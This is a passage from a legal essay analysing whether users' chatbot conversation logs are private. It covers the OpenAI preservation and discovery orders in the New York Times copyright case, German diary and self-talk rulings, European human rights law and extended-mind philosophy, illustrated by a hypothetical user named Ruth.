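The duty to preserve covers only relevant evidence, and the two sides disagreed about whether it covered deleted chats. OpenAI was keeping tens of billions of conversations, but it deleted those that users chose to delete and those it had promised business customers not to keep. When the publishers complained in January 2025, Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation". But she asked OpenAI's lawyers to suppose that a user found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete everything. "I mean, isn't that directly the problem?" she said. She also asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, and whether any law prevented this.

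The publishers tried again in May, with figures suggesting that OpenAI was deleting a significant volume of conversations. OpenAI had still not said whether it would set those chats aside without a court order. On 13 May, Wang's two-page *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The duty would last until she ordered otherwise.

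### OpenAI's objections

The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider. Its lawyers wrote that nobody had shown that the deleted chats differed from the billions the company had kept, which the publishers had not begun to analyse. They denied that the company had deleted anything because of the lawsuit, and said they had described its retention policies to the Times's lawyers in February 2024, about ten months before the publishers raised any concern. They also objected that OpenAI could no longer honour a user's request to delete a conversation about a relative's health or immigration status.

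Wang refused on 16 May. In her second *Order* (2025) she pointed out that OpenAI was assuming the deleted chats were like the surviving ones, when she wanted to find out whether they were. If people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall were more likely to delete their chats, a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying.

That is a good reason to keep enough deleted chats for a comparison, but not obviously a reason to keep them all. Wang seems to have seen this, since she invited both sides to propose limits and told them on 29 May to begin sampling. OpenAI's lawyers might have got a narrower order if they had proposed one in January. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang said repeatedly at a hearing on 27 May that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever".

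OpenAI then appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the litigation. A district judge overturns a magistrate judge's ruling on evidence only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. Stein rejected the appeal on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. He also suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings, according to the Ars Technica article *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

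The inference is permissible but weak, because people delete chats for many reasons unrelated to newspapers. Ruth might have deleted hers to hide them from her brother. A better reason for Stein to give would have been that a court can later lift an order to keep data but can't recover data that a company has destroyed. But that reasoning alone would justify keeping almost anything.

The order applied to temporary chats, which ChatGPT does not save to a user's history. Willison, a programmer who wrote about it in June 2025, noted that it also applied to text that OpenAI generated for paying customers through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. OpenAI had previously kept that text for 30 days. VentureBeat reported that, according to OpenAI, the order exempted customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, and API customers with "zero data retention" agreements. People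 with free accounts and ordinary subscriptions were not exempt, so a person like Ruth could not rely on OpenAI to delete her data.

### Two users who tried to object

Two users asked to join the case to challenge the order. Jason Bramble filed a request on behalf of Spark Innovations Corp. on 19 May. Wang denied it because a company can't appear in federal court without a lawyer, and Bramble wasn't one.

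Aidan Hunt, representing himself, filed a two-page motion on 6 June. He said that he used ChatGPT "from time to time" and sometimes typed in highly sensitive personal and commercial information, Ars Technica reported in *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*. In the motion, he claimed a constitutional right to privacy, a contractual right to have his chats deleted on schedule, and an interest in stopping what he called a nationwide mass surveillance program.

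Wang's *Order* (2025) of 20 June denied a ChatGPT user's motion to intervene. He had not attached a pleading that set out his legal claim, and he had filed too late, because the publishers had complained about the deletions in a letter filed in February. Wang also found that his privacy was unrelated to whether OpenAI had infringed copyrights. His fear that the publishers would see his chats depended on later orders that she had not made. She wrote that the data was being kept to find out whether the deleted logs differed from the others, not to disclose them.

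In a footnote, she rejected the phrase about mass surveillance. She wrote that a company was holding data for the limited purposes of a lawsuit, and that "The judiciary is not a law enforcement agency."

The decision is hard to fault under the rules on joining a lawsuit, and the missing pleading would have been enough to deny Hunt's motion. But the reasoning leaves ordinary users very little room to object. Hunt missed his chance to object to the keeping of his chats because he had not been following the filings in the copyright case in February, and he could not yet object to their disclosure because nobody had ordered it. Wang ordered disclosure five months later, but of chats from the archive that OpenAI kept anyway, not the deleted ones.

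Wang also saw no sign that OpenAI couldn't fight the order on its own. OpenAI did fight hard, but its interests differed from those of its users, who want nobody to read their chats. It wanted to win a copyright case, and part of its defence was that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to newspapers. Testing that defence requires someone to look at what people use ChatGPT for.

### How the duty ended

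The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) records the agreement that the two sides filed on 9 October 2025. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats had ended on 26 September, after four and a half months, but the company would keep what it had already set aside, with no end date. A chat that a user deleted in July 2025 could therefore still exist, while one deleted in October would be erased on the usual schedule.

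There were two exceptions. OpenAI did not have to keep data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, regardless of the user's nationality. It also agreed to go on keeping the logs of accounts associated with about 90 web domains listed by the publishers, wherever the users were. The list includes the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, the social network Parler and dozens of obscure news sites with names such as nynewsdaily.org. The publishers may have suspected these sites of using ChatGPT to rewrite their articles. They can ask to add more domains, and OpenAI must discuss such requests in good faith.

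### Is an order to keep chats a seizure?

On 29 September 2025, before the two sides had filed their agreement, the lawyer Christopher Warren argued that Wang's order violated the Fourth Amendment. Warren (2025), in *The Surveillance State*, reasons that a court is part of the government, and that Wang took control of users' deleted chats by making OpenAI keep them. He considers this a seizure, and says the government may not seize everything from everyone. He also worries that if police later request the archive as business records, the government will have created the records and then used the third-party doctrine to read them.

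In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court defined a seizure of property as a meaningful interference with someone's possessory interest in it. Users can argue that they possess their chats. In *Seymour*, the Colorado case about search histories, the court held that copying a user's history was a seizure. In *Chatrie*, Justice Gorsuch cited the power to delete the location data as one reason it belonged to the user.

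The closest precedent, *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), suggests that the order was not a seizure. Investigators had asked internet companies to keep copies of a suspect's account data while they sought the legal authority to read it. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not a seizure, because he could still use his accounts and the investigators could not see the copies without further legal process. Both points apply to ChatGPT's users in 2025. But the requests in *Rosenow* covered only data that already existed, whereas Wang's order covered conversations that people deleted in the following months. A user who deletes a conversation also wants it gone, so being able to keep reading it would not meet her objection.

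Wang's footnote is a weaker reply, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the whole government, not just the police. In *Boyd*, the 1886 case about the glass invoice, a judge made the unconstitutional demand, and in Senator Packwood's case a judge asked whether a Senate committee's subpoena was reasonable. A better reply is that Wang acted for private litigants and that the order gave no official a way to read the chats. Courts routinely tell companies to stop deleting emails, including messages from people outside the lawsuit. If each such order were a seizure from every correspondent, ordinary lawsuits would become very hard to run.

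Even a seizure is lawful if it is reasonable, so the dispute would then be about breadth, and Warren has a point there. In October the publishers accepted a limit of about 90 domains, which suggests that an order to keep all deleted chats was no longer needed by then and may never have needed to be so broad.

His point about business records is harder to defend. OpenAI did not keep the deleted chats in the ordinary course of its work, but a federal statute had required Mitch Miller's banks to keep copies of his cheques, and Justice Powell held that this did not change the analysis. *Chatrie* and the difference between a cheque and a conversation are stronger grounds for Ruth's argument than the reason OpenAI still has a copy.

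### Twenty million conversations

At the same time, the parties disputed how many logs OpenAI should hand over. In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, and in July they asked Wang for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million and said it would remove identifying details. The publishers accepted that number in August and picked the conversations from a list that showed only limited data about each one, such as its date.

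The two sides then disagreed about the terms of their agreement. The publishers thought they were getting the whole sample, while OpenAI said it was only a pool in which to search for relevant conversations. In October, OpenAI proposed an alternative, which it describes in its updated memorandum to Stein (OpenAI, 2025). The parties would search the 20 million conversations for agreed terms and for strings of words that matched the plaintiffs' works, and OpenAI would hand over the matches. For the rest, software would sort conversations by type, so that the publishers could learn how people used ChatGPT without reading what they wrote.

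This proposal is attractive because few of the conversations are likely to contain the publishers' material. The publishers' own expert had estimated the share at between 0.001 and 0.006 percent, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. The publishers' lawyers and experts would receive the other nearly 20 million only because they were in the sample.

Wang ordered production of all 20 million logs in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. Federal judges decide whether a demand is proportionate by comparing the likely benefit of the evidence with the burden of producing it. The rule does not mention privacy, so judges tend to treat it as one of the burdens. Wang found every conversation relevant because those that reproduced articles bore on the publishers' claims and the others bore on OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission.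 She called the users' privacy interests "sincere" but considered the burden minimal because 20 million was a small part of tens of billions, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the logs.

OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010). The Securities and Exchange Commission was suing a hedge fund manager and wanted recordings of thousands of calls that prosecutors had wiretapped. The Second Circuit held that the trial judge had gone too far by ordering disclosure without limiting it to relevant conversations, because hundreds of innocent people were on the recordings. It also held that a protective order was not enough, since it would not prevent the initial disclosure to the SEC. OpenAI also cited a 2021 ruling about the weight-loss app Noom, in which a judge in the same district court as the Times case had required search terms to keep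 users' irrelevant remarks about food and stress private.

On 5 January 2026 Stein affirmed Wang's orders. He distinguished *Rajaratnam* because the calls in that case came from secret and possibly illegal wiretaps. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026), he thought privacy interests were weaker in conversations "which users voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI" than in secretly recorded calls. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had kept the logs lawfully (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). Stein also found no authority requiring Wang to choose the least burdensome method or to explain why she had rejected OpenAI's.

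The judge was probably right about the rule. The passage OpenAI cited requires judges to limit discovery when a party can get the same information from another, less burdensome source, and a filter applied to the same logs is not another source. His distinction between wiretaps and chats is less convincing. A user knows that OpenAI receives her messages, just as someone on the telephone knows that the other person is listening. But she has not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read them, and the court in *Rajaratnam* was worried about that kind of disclosure.

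The publishers had a practical reason to refuse the filter, since the party that runs a search controls what it finds. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) suggests that OpenAI expected to control what the logs would reveal when it offered the sample, and that the plan backfired. Both sides could have agreed on search terms, as they had for other evidence in the case, but search terms are hard to write for a summary that conveys an article without repeating its wording.

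### What de-identification removes

OpenAI's process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. The company explained in two sworn statements that the process does not remove private information that doesn't identify anyone, such as medical details, finances or trading strategies. It may also fail to keep people anonymous. In 2006 AOL published search queries from 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches. OpenAI's lawyers cited this example in their memorandum.

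If Ruth's Tuesday conversation had been in the sample, the software should have removed her name and her brother's. The burst pipe, the dead laptop, the shouting match and the $9,000 would probably have remained. A lawyer in New York could not have identified her from those details. Her brother would have recognized her at once, but the protective order would have kept the log from him. These protections cover most of what matters to Ruth, but they do less for someone who objects to a stranger reading an hour of her private thoughts, with or without her name on them.

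The Times had made a similar objection on its own behalf when OpenAI asked for the chats that Times employees held with ChatExplorer, an internal tool that used OpenAI's models. It said that its staff might have typed in sensitive information and that some of it fell under the reporters' privilege, and Wang denied the request. OpenAI asked why private details should be protected when a Times journalist typed them but not when a member of the public did. One answer is that the Times could claim a privilege for its staff, while nobody had claimed one for any user in the sample. But users never had a chance to, even though both sides accepted that some of the 20 million conversations contained privileged material. In an earlier case that also involved the Times, the Second Circuit wrote that protecting absent people "rests heavily upon the shoulders of the trial judge". Wang considered the users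 only as a group, in terms of the total number of logs and the safeguards.

### Eighty-eight million more

In February 2026, shortly before the deadline for exchanging evidence, the publishers alleged that OpenAI had another store of logs, and Wang ordered the company to explain what it contained (Whitford, 2026, *OpenAI faces possible expanded ChatGPT log production as US discovery closes*). On 9 March, in the order that also covered Greg Brockman's journal, she told OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations, which were already anonymous. Bloomberg Law reports that they predate a filter OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, which makes them more likely than later ones to contain copied text. The parties were to settle the privacy safeguards in a confidential conference (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations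 in US copyright cases*), so users could not follow that discussion either.

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations, kept deleting logs after Wang's order of May 2025, and replaced millions of the conversations the publishers had picked for the sample. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the court in May 2025 by saying that it had no system for searching large sets of logs for particular content. The publishers say that OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, contradicted this when they questioned him a second time in April 2026. These are one side's accusations. If they are true, users also have a grievance. The parties settled on a sample because OpenAI said that it couldn't search everything, but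 searching all the logs for copied passages might have found the relevant conversations without handing over millions of irrelevant ones.

The publishers also complain that OpenAI redacted the sample so heavily that it became "unusable". Wang and Stein had relied on redaction to protect users. It could do that and still spoil the evidence, because the details that would identify Ruth are often the ones that show what she was using ChatGPT for.

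The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs for any purpose, to find that ChatGPT's logs show substantial and systematic copying, and to tell the jury so. The main reason for handing over conversations that had nothing to do with newspapers was that they could support OpenAI's fair use defence. If the court grants the first request, OpenAI can no longer use the sample for that, though the publishers would still have read the conversations.

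The case was still going on in September 2026, when the United States government (2026) filed a brief warning that a misreading of fair use would hold back the development of language models.

### From a copyright case to a criminal one

Stein's order of 5 January was about anonymous logs in a civil suit. Six weeks later, Judge Rakoff relied on it when he explained why Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant, had no privilege in his conversations with Claude. Rakoff's *Memorandum* (2026) cites the order for the proposition that AI users "do not have substantial privacy interests" in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to the company and that it keeps in the normal course of business.

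That goes further than what Stein had to decide. He was reviewing whether Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the publishers' need for evidence, and he held that she had, given the three safeguards. None of those safeguards protected Heppner. The prosecutors knew his name, wanted his documents in particular, and meant to use them to convict him. Stein had also found the privacy interest in chats weaker than in wiretapped calls, a comparison Rakoff left out.

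Rakoff did not need to cite Stein's finding, because he had other grounds for denying the privilege, and he introduced the finding with the words "More generally". But he stated it as a general rule about AI users, and other judges can quote it that way.

Heppner used a different company's product and had no part in the copyright case. OpenAI had argued there for its users' privacy to limit what its opponents could see, and it had no reason to argue about criminal defendants or privilege. If Hunt's motion had succeeded, someone could at least have asked Stein to limit his finding to anonymous logs under a protective order.

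## Diaries and self-talk in German courts

Judge Rakoff treated a chat as information that a user had given to a company. A German judge would also ask whether the words belong to a part of life that the state may not intrude on at all. In 2005 and 2011, Germany's highest criminal court overturned murder convictions because the trial judges had relied on recordings of suspects talking to themselves. Diaries get weaker protection, and a chat log is more like a diary than like talking to oneself.

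### The core area of private life

Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, declares human dignity inviolable, and Article 2 gives everyone the right to develop their personality freely. The Federal Constitutional Court reads the two together as a general right of personality, which lets people decide what to disclose about their own lives. The state may restrict that right for a good enough reason. But the court recognises a core area of private life that the state may not enter for any reason, however serious the crime. It derives this core from human dignity and from a clause that protects the essence of every basic right.

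Some conversations also belong to the protected core of private life, because people develop their personalities in contact with others. The court includes confidential conversations with the people someone trusts most, as long as the speakers can reasonably assume that nobody else is listening. These conversations stay in the core even if they also cover everyday matters, but conversations about planning or committing a crime generally fall outside it.

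Section 100d of the Code of Criminal Procedure applies this to covert surveillance, meaning intercepted calls and messages, spyware on a suspect's device and bugs in homes. Investigators may not begin if the facts suggest that they would learn only things from the core. If they pick up core material anyway, they may not use it and must delete it immediately. The first rule would rarely protect chatbot users, because few accounts contain only intimate reflection. Section 100d does not cover the open seizure of a phone or of stored files, so a judge deciding about a seized log has to apply the constitution directly.

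### Notes written on a psychologist's advice

In October 1986 a court in Dortmund sentenced a man to life in prison for murdering a woman the year before. He denied it, and the evidence was circumstantial. Police had found diary-like notes in his room at his parents' house. He said that a psychologist had advised him to write them, and he had not discussed them with anyone outside the criminal proceedings. Over the defence's objection, an expert witness described three of the notes to the judges.

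The defendant had written the notes 17 and 8 months before the killing. They describe his despair at not finding a girlfriend and his fear that he would commit a sex crime without therapy. One evening in December 1984 he had fought the urge for half an hour. In the notes he did not mention the victim or plan a particular attack. An appeal court overturned the sentence but not the finding of guilt, and a second trial ended in 14 years' imprisonment and confinement in a psychiatric hospital. He then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the use of his notes had violated his rights.

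The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 14 September 1989* sets out a test for whether a diary belongs to the core of private life. The answer depends on whether the writer wanted to keep the contents secret, how personal they are, and how strongly they affect other people or the public. Notes about a crime that the writer is planning or has committed fall outside the core. Investigators may look through a diary to find out what it contains, but with the utmost restraint. Prosecutors may use notes outside the core only if the public interest outweighs the writer's privacy in that particular case.

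The eight judges split 4–4 over how the test applied. Justices Träger, Klein, Kruis and Kirchhof thought the notes fell outside the core. They doubted that the notes could be wholly private, because by writing his thoughts down the man had released them from the domain "which he alone controls" and risked someone else getting hold of them. But they relied mainly on the contents, which helped to explain the killing and suggested that he was dangerous. They also argued that human dignity supported reading the notes, because it requires courts to punish in proportion to guilt, and to do that a court has to understand the person it is judging.

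Justices Mahrenholz, Böckenförde, Graßhof and Franßen replied that writing down an inner monologue does not make it less personal. The man had been trying to understand himself and find some peace, and had made no effort to look good. In their view, the state must leave such writing as free as thought.

They also objected to reading the notes with hindsight. They argued that a person who writes about an impulse that frightens him, and later gives in to it, would open the earlier writing to the police, which he could neither foresee nor control. Almost anything that reveals a suspect's state of mind might help explain a crime. If that were enough, any suspicion would remove the protection, and no core of private life would remain protected in criminal cases. They would have excluded the notes even as evidence in the man's favour if he objected.

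The opposing judges have the better argument about hindsight. The Träger group's point about fair punishment would be persuasive if the notes had affected only the sentence, but the Dortmund court also used them as evidence that the defendant was the killer. The Träger group is more convincing on danger to others, because someone who read the notes in December 1984 might have been able to get him more help.

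Under its statute, the court cannot find a violation on a tied vote, so the man lost. No majority has therefore endorsed either view of how writing down a thought affects its legal protection.

### Alone in a clinic and a car

The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) then had to decide what the tie meant for people who talk to themselves. BGH (2005) concerned a farmer who was beaten to death in his living room in 1998. The suspect had moved into a hut on the farm, and the farmer had told him to leave. In 2003 detectives reopened the case and, with a judge's permission, bugged the suspect's single room in a rehabilitation clinic.

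One evening a colleague phoned and told him that the police had been asking her about his aggressive behaviour. After the call he shouted "very aggressive" three times and then shouted repeatedly that he should have shot "him" in the head. The trial court concluded that he meant the farmer and was thinking that another method would have drawn less suspicion.

The BGH overturned the murder conviction, most importantly because the defendant had not been speaking to anyone. The clinic room also counted as a home, and his words were open to interpretation. The judges described self-talk as thoughts that surface involuntarily, such as fears, judgements and instructions to oneself. A conversation about a crime normally falls outside the core, but the judges took "conversation" in the statute to mean words intended for other people to notice. They thought self-talk would fall within the core even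 under the Träger group's reasoning, because he had not recorded his words in any lasting form that others could access.

They left open whether police may use a kidnapper's self-talk to find the child, and whether a defendant may use self-talk that clears him.

BGH (2011) concerned a man convicted in Cologne, with his sister and her husband, of murdering his wife. The families had been fighting over the couple's son. Police never found her body, but they had bugged his car, again with a judge's permission, and recorded him over several days while he was alone in it. He said that his wife was long dead and, as if speaking to his sister, "we killed her". The trial judges treated this as close to a confession.

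The BGH overturned all three convictions and ordered a new trial. It held that the man's self-talk belonged to the core because of five circumstances taken together:

1. He was communicating only with himself.
2. He was not speaking in public.
3. He may not have been conscious of what he was saying.
4. His words were identical with his inner thoughts.
5. Spoken words are fleeting.

A car is not a home under the Basic Law, but the judges thought it was private enough because only secret state surveillance could have captured what the defendant said there. They held that the content of self-talk in such a place is not decisive, so even an apparent confession to murder was inadmissible, both against him and against his sister and her husband. The code of criminal procedure then had no rule protecting the core of private life from bugs outside the home, so the judges based the ban directly on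 the constitution.

They distinguished the 1989 notes on three grounds. The writer had put his thoughts on paper and might have gone over them as he wrote. He had voluntarily let the police take the notes. And because he wrote them before the killing, the authorities could in theory have used them to prevent it.

### Ruth's conversation and the five circumstances

Suppose that Ruth lives in Cologne and the police have her log. She wrote her messages for ChatGPT to understand and answer, so she was not communicating only with herself. The BGH distinguished self-talk from dialogue because self-talk isn't meant to be intelligible. Her lawyer could reply that a conversation in the statutory sense needs words intended for others, and that she intended no person to read hers. That argument is respectable, but it depends on whether a chatbot counts as one of the "others". ChatGPT also steered the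 conversation, as when it asked about the quarrel, which doesn't happen when a man talks to himself alone in his car. Even if a judge accepted ChatGPT as something like a trusted friend, a talk with a friend about a crime usually falls outside the core.

The setting helps her somewhat, because she was at home, late at night, with nobody else reading. But the police did not need a bug to obtain her words, because OpenAI had already stored them. Tageblatt's *Viele Nutzer vertrauen KI-Chatbots intime Themen an* (2026) reports that people often use chatbots to discuss mental health, money and relationships, despite serious worries about data protection. Those users want secrecy, which counts in their favour under the diary test, but it is harder to say that they feel unobserved.

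She almost certainly chose her words consciously, since she typed them and could have deleted a sentence before sending it. A distressed person who speaks aloud to a chatbot is closer to the man in the car, but still knows that she is addressing something.

Ruth's best argument is that the log matches her inner thoughts. People often write diary entries after they have settled a question, but on Tuesday she typed while she was changing her mind, so the log follows her thinking more closely than most diaries do. However, the warning that a claim would be fraud came from ChatGPT, so some of the reasoning that led her to drop the idea was not originally hers.

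OpenAI stored the log with timestamps, and Ruth reopened it two days later, so it was not fleeting. This circumstance hurts her most, because in 2005 the judges gave weight to the fact that the man's words had taken no lasting form. Three of the five circumstances therefore count against her, and the other two help only in part. A judge who follows the BGH would probably treat the log as something like a diary.

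### What the diary test would do for her

Under the 1989 test, the contents matter. Ruth's Thursday message reports an offence she has just committed, which puts it outside the core. Her Tuesday conversation is harder to classify. The Mahrenholz group would probably have protected it, because their example of someone who writes about a temptation and later gives in to it fits her almost exactly. The Träger group would have answered that the conversation explains the later fraud.

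Even so, she might keep most of it out. The Träger group allowed the use of private notes "in cases of serious crime", and the charge before it was murder. A false claim for one laptop is a much weaker reason to read an hour of messages about her brother. The BGH had already overturned a perjury conviction in 1964 because the trial court had relied on the defendant's diary. A German judge could reasonably admit the sentence from Thursday and exclude the family quarrel, a distinction the Fifth Amendment does not make.

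As with Richard Kim's claims of privilege, somebody has to read the log first. The Federal Constitutional Court's requirement of restraint means fewer people see the private parts, but at least one official still does. The alternative would put every diary and chat log out of reach, including those that contain plans for a murder. The Mahrenholz group did not want that either and accepted a preliminary look.

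A company's possession of the record also matters less in Germany. The Träger group's remark about the risk of access by others resembles Justice Powell's reasoning in *Miller*, but Powell left the bank's customer with no protection, whereas the German judges moved the notes from absolute protection to a weighing of interests. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court let investigators seize emails from a provider's server under the ordinary rules, but told them to leave out messages that showed signs of belonging to the core. A log on OpenAI's servers is more like those emails than like a notebook in a bedroom.

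A further right protects the confidentiality of computer systems that people use as their own. The Federal Constitutional Court's 2025 decision *1 BvR 180/23* describes it as covering systems that hold enough data that access could give a telling picture of someone's personality. The court said in 2016 that this protection against secret access includes personal data on outside servers, if the owner was justified in trusting that it would stay confidential. A long chat history fits that description well. The protection is not absolute, so it would help Ruth mainly by limiting police use of spyware and similar covert methods to more serious crimes.

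Police who seize her phone openly would have an easier time. In BGH (2025), the court allowed officers to press a suspect's finger to the sensor, provided that a judge had ordered a search intended to find phones and that access to the data was proportionate. This is close to the Ninth Circuit's result in *Payne* and more useful to investigators in practice than any theory about diaries.

### Chat histories in recent German debate

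At a criminal law conference in Frankfurt on 10 October 2025, the doctoral researcher Leonardo Braguinski compared chat histories to diaries, as Funcke (2025) reports in *Tagungsbericht „Junges Wirtschaftsstrafrecht 7.0”*. He said that people confide more in chatbots than in some confessionals or therapy sessions, and that investigators can in principle seize the chats. He criticised the fingerprint ruling for treating an unlocked phone as a digital version of older police work, although the phone reveals things that officers could not otherwise have learned without force. But he saw no way under current legal doctrine to prevent the seizure of a smartphone.

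Braguinski's comparison of chat histories to diaries is sound, but it supports less protection than it seems to. If a chat history is a diary, its owner gets the 1989 test, with its exception for notes about crimes and its weighing of interests. To get the absolute protection given to the man in the car, a defendant would have to show that typing to a chatbot is closer to talking to oneself. Braguinski's other comparison, with confession and therapy, does not show this, because both are conversations with another person.

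On 17 September 2026, a court in Cologne applied data-protection law to intimate chatbot data in a case that the German federation of consumer organisations had brought against Snap over My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, reports the court's finding that a company needs express consent to process sensitive data typed into a chatbot, even if the user volunteers it. A pre-ticked box is not consent. *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026) reports that Snapchat may not use personal information from these chats for advertising without such consent, and that the federation argued the bot deliberately encourages people to share it.

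The ruling binds a company and does not restrict the police, but its reasoning contrasts sharply with the New York decisions. Judges Stein and Rakoff counted it against users that they had volunteered their chats, whereas the Cologne ruling did not treat volunteering a fact as permission for the company to use it however it liked.

### Seized records and the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights has no equivalent of Germany's absolute core for diaries. Article 8 of the European Convention protects private life and correspondence, but lets a state interfere if its law allows it and the interference is necessary for a purpose such as preventing crime. In *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the court said that the right against self-incrimination does not extend to material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents obtained under a warrant.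 A diary or a chat log already exists when the police arrive, so the court would probably treat it as the US Supreme Court treated a lawyer's notes in *Andresen*.

The court has been stricter about how officials sort what they seize. In *Saber v. Norway* (2020), police had copied a phone containing messages to and from lawyers, and the court found a violation of Article 8 because Norwegian law had no clear procedure for filtering out the privileged messages. It faulted Estonia's safeguards on similar grounds in *Särgava v. Estonia* (2021), after police had seized a lawyer's laptop and phone. Both cases concerned legal privilege, which does not cover Ruth's Tuesday conversation. If she later used the same account to prepare questions for her lawyer, she could argue from *Saber* that the law must set out a filtering procedure before police search the account.

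## Is a reflective conversation with a model a form of thought?

In Germany, a man whose car was bugged won his appeal partly because the court considered his words identical with his inner thoughts. In *The state can read your mind*, the psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones argues that the law treats thinking as something that happens only inside the skull, although people also think in notebooks, unsent emails and exchanges with AI. He would protect exploratory, unfinished typing as fully as silent thought, so the state could not obtain it even with a warrant. *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, makes a related complaint about American law, that a chat produces "a transcript of our real-time thoughts" which the law then treats as a third party's business record.

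McCarthy-Jones's proposal depends on the psychological claim that Ruth was thinking when she typed on Tuesday and the legal claim that the record should therefore get the protection that thought gets. The psychological claim is much easier to defend.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees takes about a second in the head but about 300 milliseconds on the screen, including the time needed to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should call it thinking when part of it happens on a screen. They make the same argument about shuffling Scrabble tiles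 to find a word, and mention a philosopher who thinks best by writing.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks to the museum too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. On their view, if Otto had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have had a different belief with the same brain. The philosopher Brie Gertler, who has criticised the argument, calls the part about beliefs more contentious than the part about thinking.

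Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's notebook part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically accepts what he finds, and he consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. In 1998 they thought that the internet would probably lack several of these features, but that some files on a person's own computer might have them.

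Ruth can easily reach her chat history, but it does badly on the other three criteria. She doesn't consult it before she acts, and she wouldn't accept a sentence just because she found it there. She also hadn't accepted "I could just put it down" when she typed it. She was trying the idea out, and she rejected it that night. Someone who has ChatGPT keep a list of his medicines and takes whatever the list says is much closer to Otto.

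The Otto argument therefore protects the wrong records. It works best for settled facts that a person relies on, such as a dose or an address, and worst for a record of someone working through doubts. A shopkeeper who runs his business from an account book would have a better claim than a diarist. *Boyd* had the same defect, since its 1886 rule protected an invoice for glass as fully as a diary.

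The Tetris argument suits Ruth better. Her messages and ChatGPT's replies moved her from one view to another, much as shuffling Scrabble tiles turns up a word, and anyone would call this thinking if she had done it all in her head. But the police would get a transcript, which only records the thinking, just as a photograph of a Scrabble rack may show exactly how a player was thinking without being part of the thinking. Ruth's lawyer can rightly answer that exposure hurts her just as much either way. But then the lawyer no longer needs the theory that the log is part of her mind, because a complete record of her thoughts is private enough without it.

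Clark and Chalmers did expect their view to have moral consequences, and suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes matter as much as interfering with the person. The law already treats clothing or eyeglasses as extensions of the body for some purposes, and Mala Chatterjee, in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, would treat objects that work like Otto's notebook in a similar way. That would help Ruth if someone altered or destroyed her history, but it would help her less against the police, who copy the log and leave her able to use everything in it.

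### Trying out ideas in private

In *Intellectual Privacy* (2008), the law professor Neil Richards argues that the First Amendment gives a reason to protect records of what people read and think about, because people must be able to develop ideas in private if they are to say something worthwhile in public. He starts from freedom of thought and works outwards to private spaces, the right to read and confidential communication, so his argument doesn't depend on where the mind ends. The Colorado Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way in *Seymour* when it told judges to take special care with warrants for searches.

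This describes Ruth's Tuesday conversation well, since trying out a bad idea helped her reject it. Richards's argument also covers her questions about the claim form, so a court following it would not have to separate reflection from research. But it supports only closer scrutiny of a demand for the log, which is far less than the immunity McCarthy-Jones wants.

The argument also relies partly on a prediction that people will stop exploring ideas if they fear someone will read what they write. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, gives mixed evidence. Participants often told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the exchange felt private and free of judgement. Yet those who knew more about how companies handle data were not reliably more worried or more careful. That weakens the prediction, though interviews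 with current users miss anyone who has already stopped using chatbots because of the risk.

### A husband, a hammer and a brain scan

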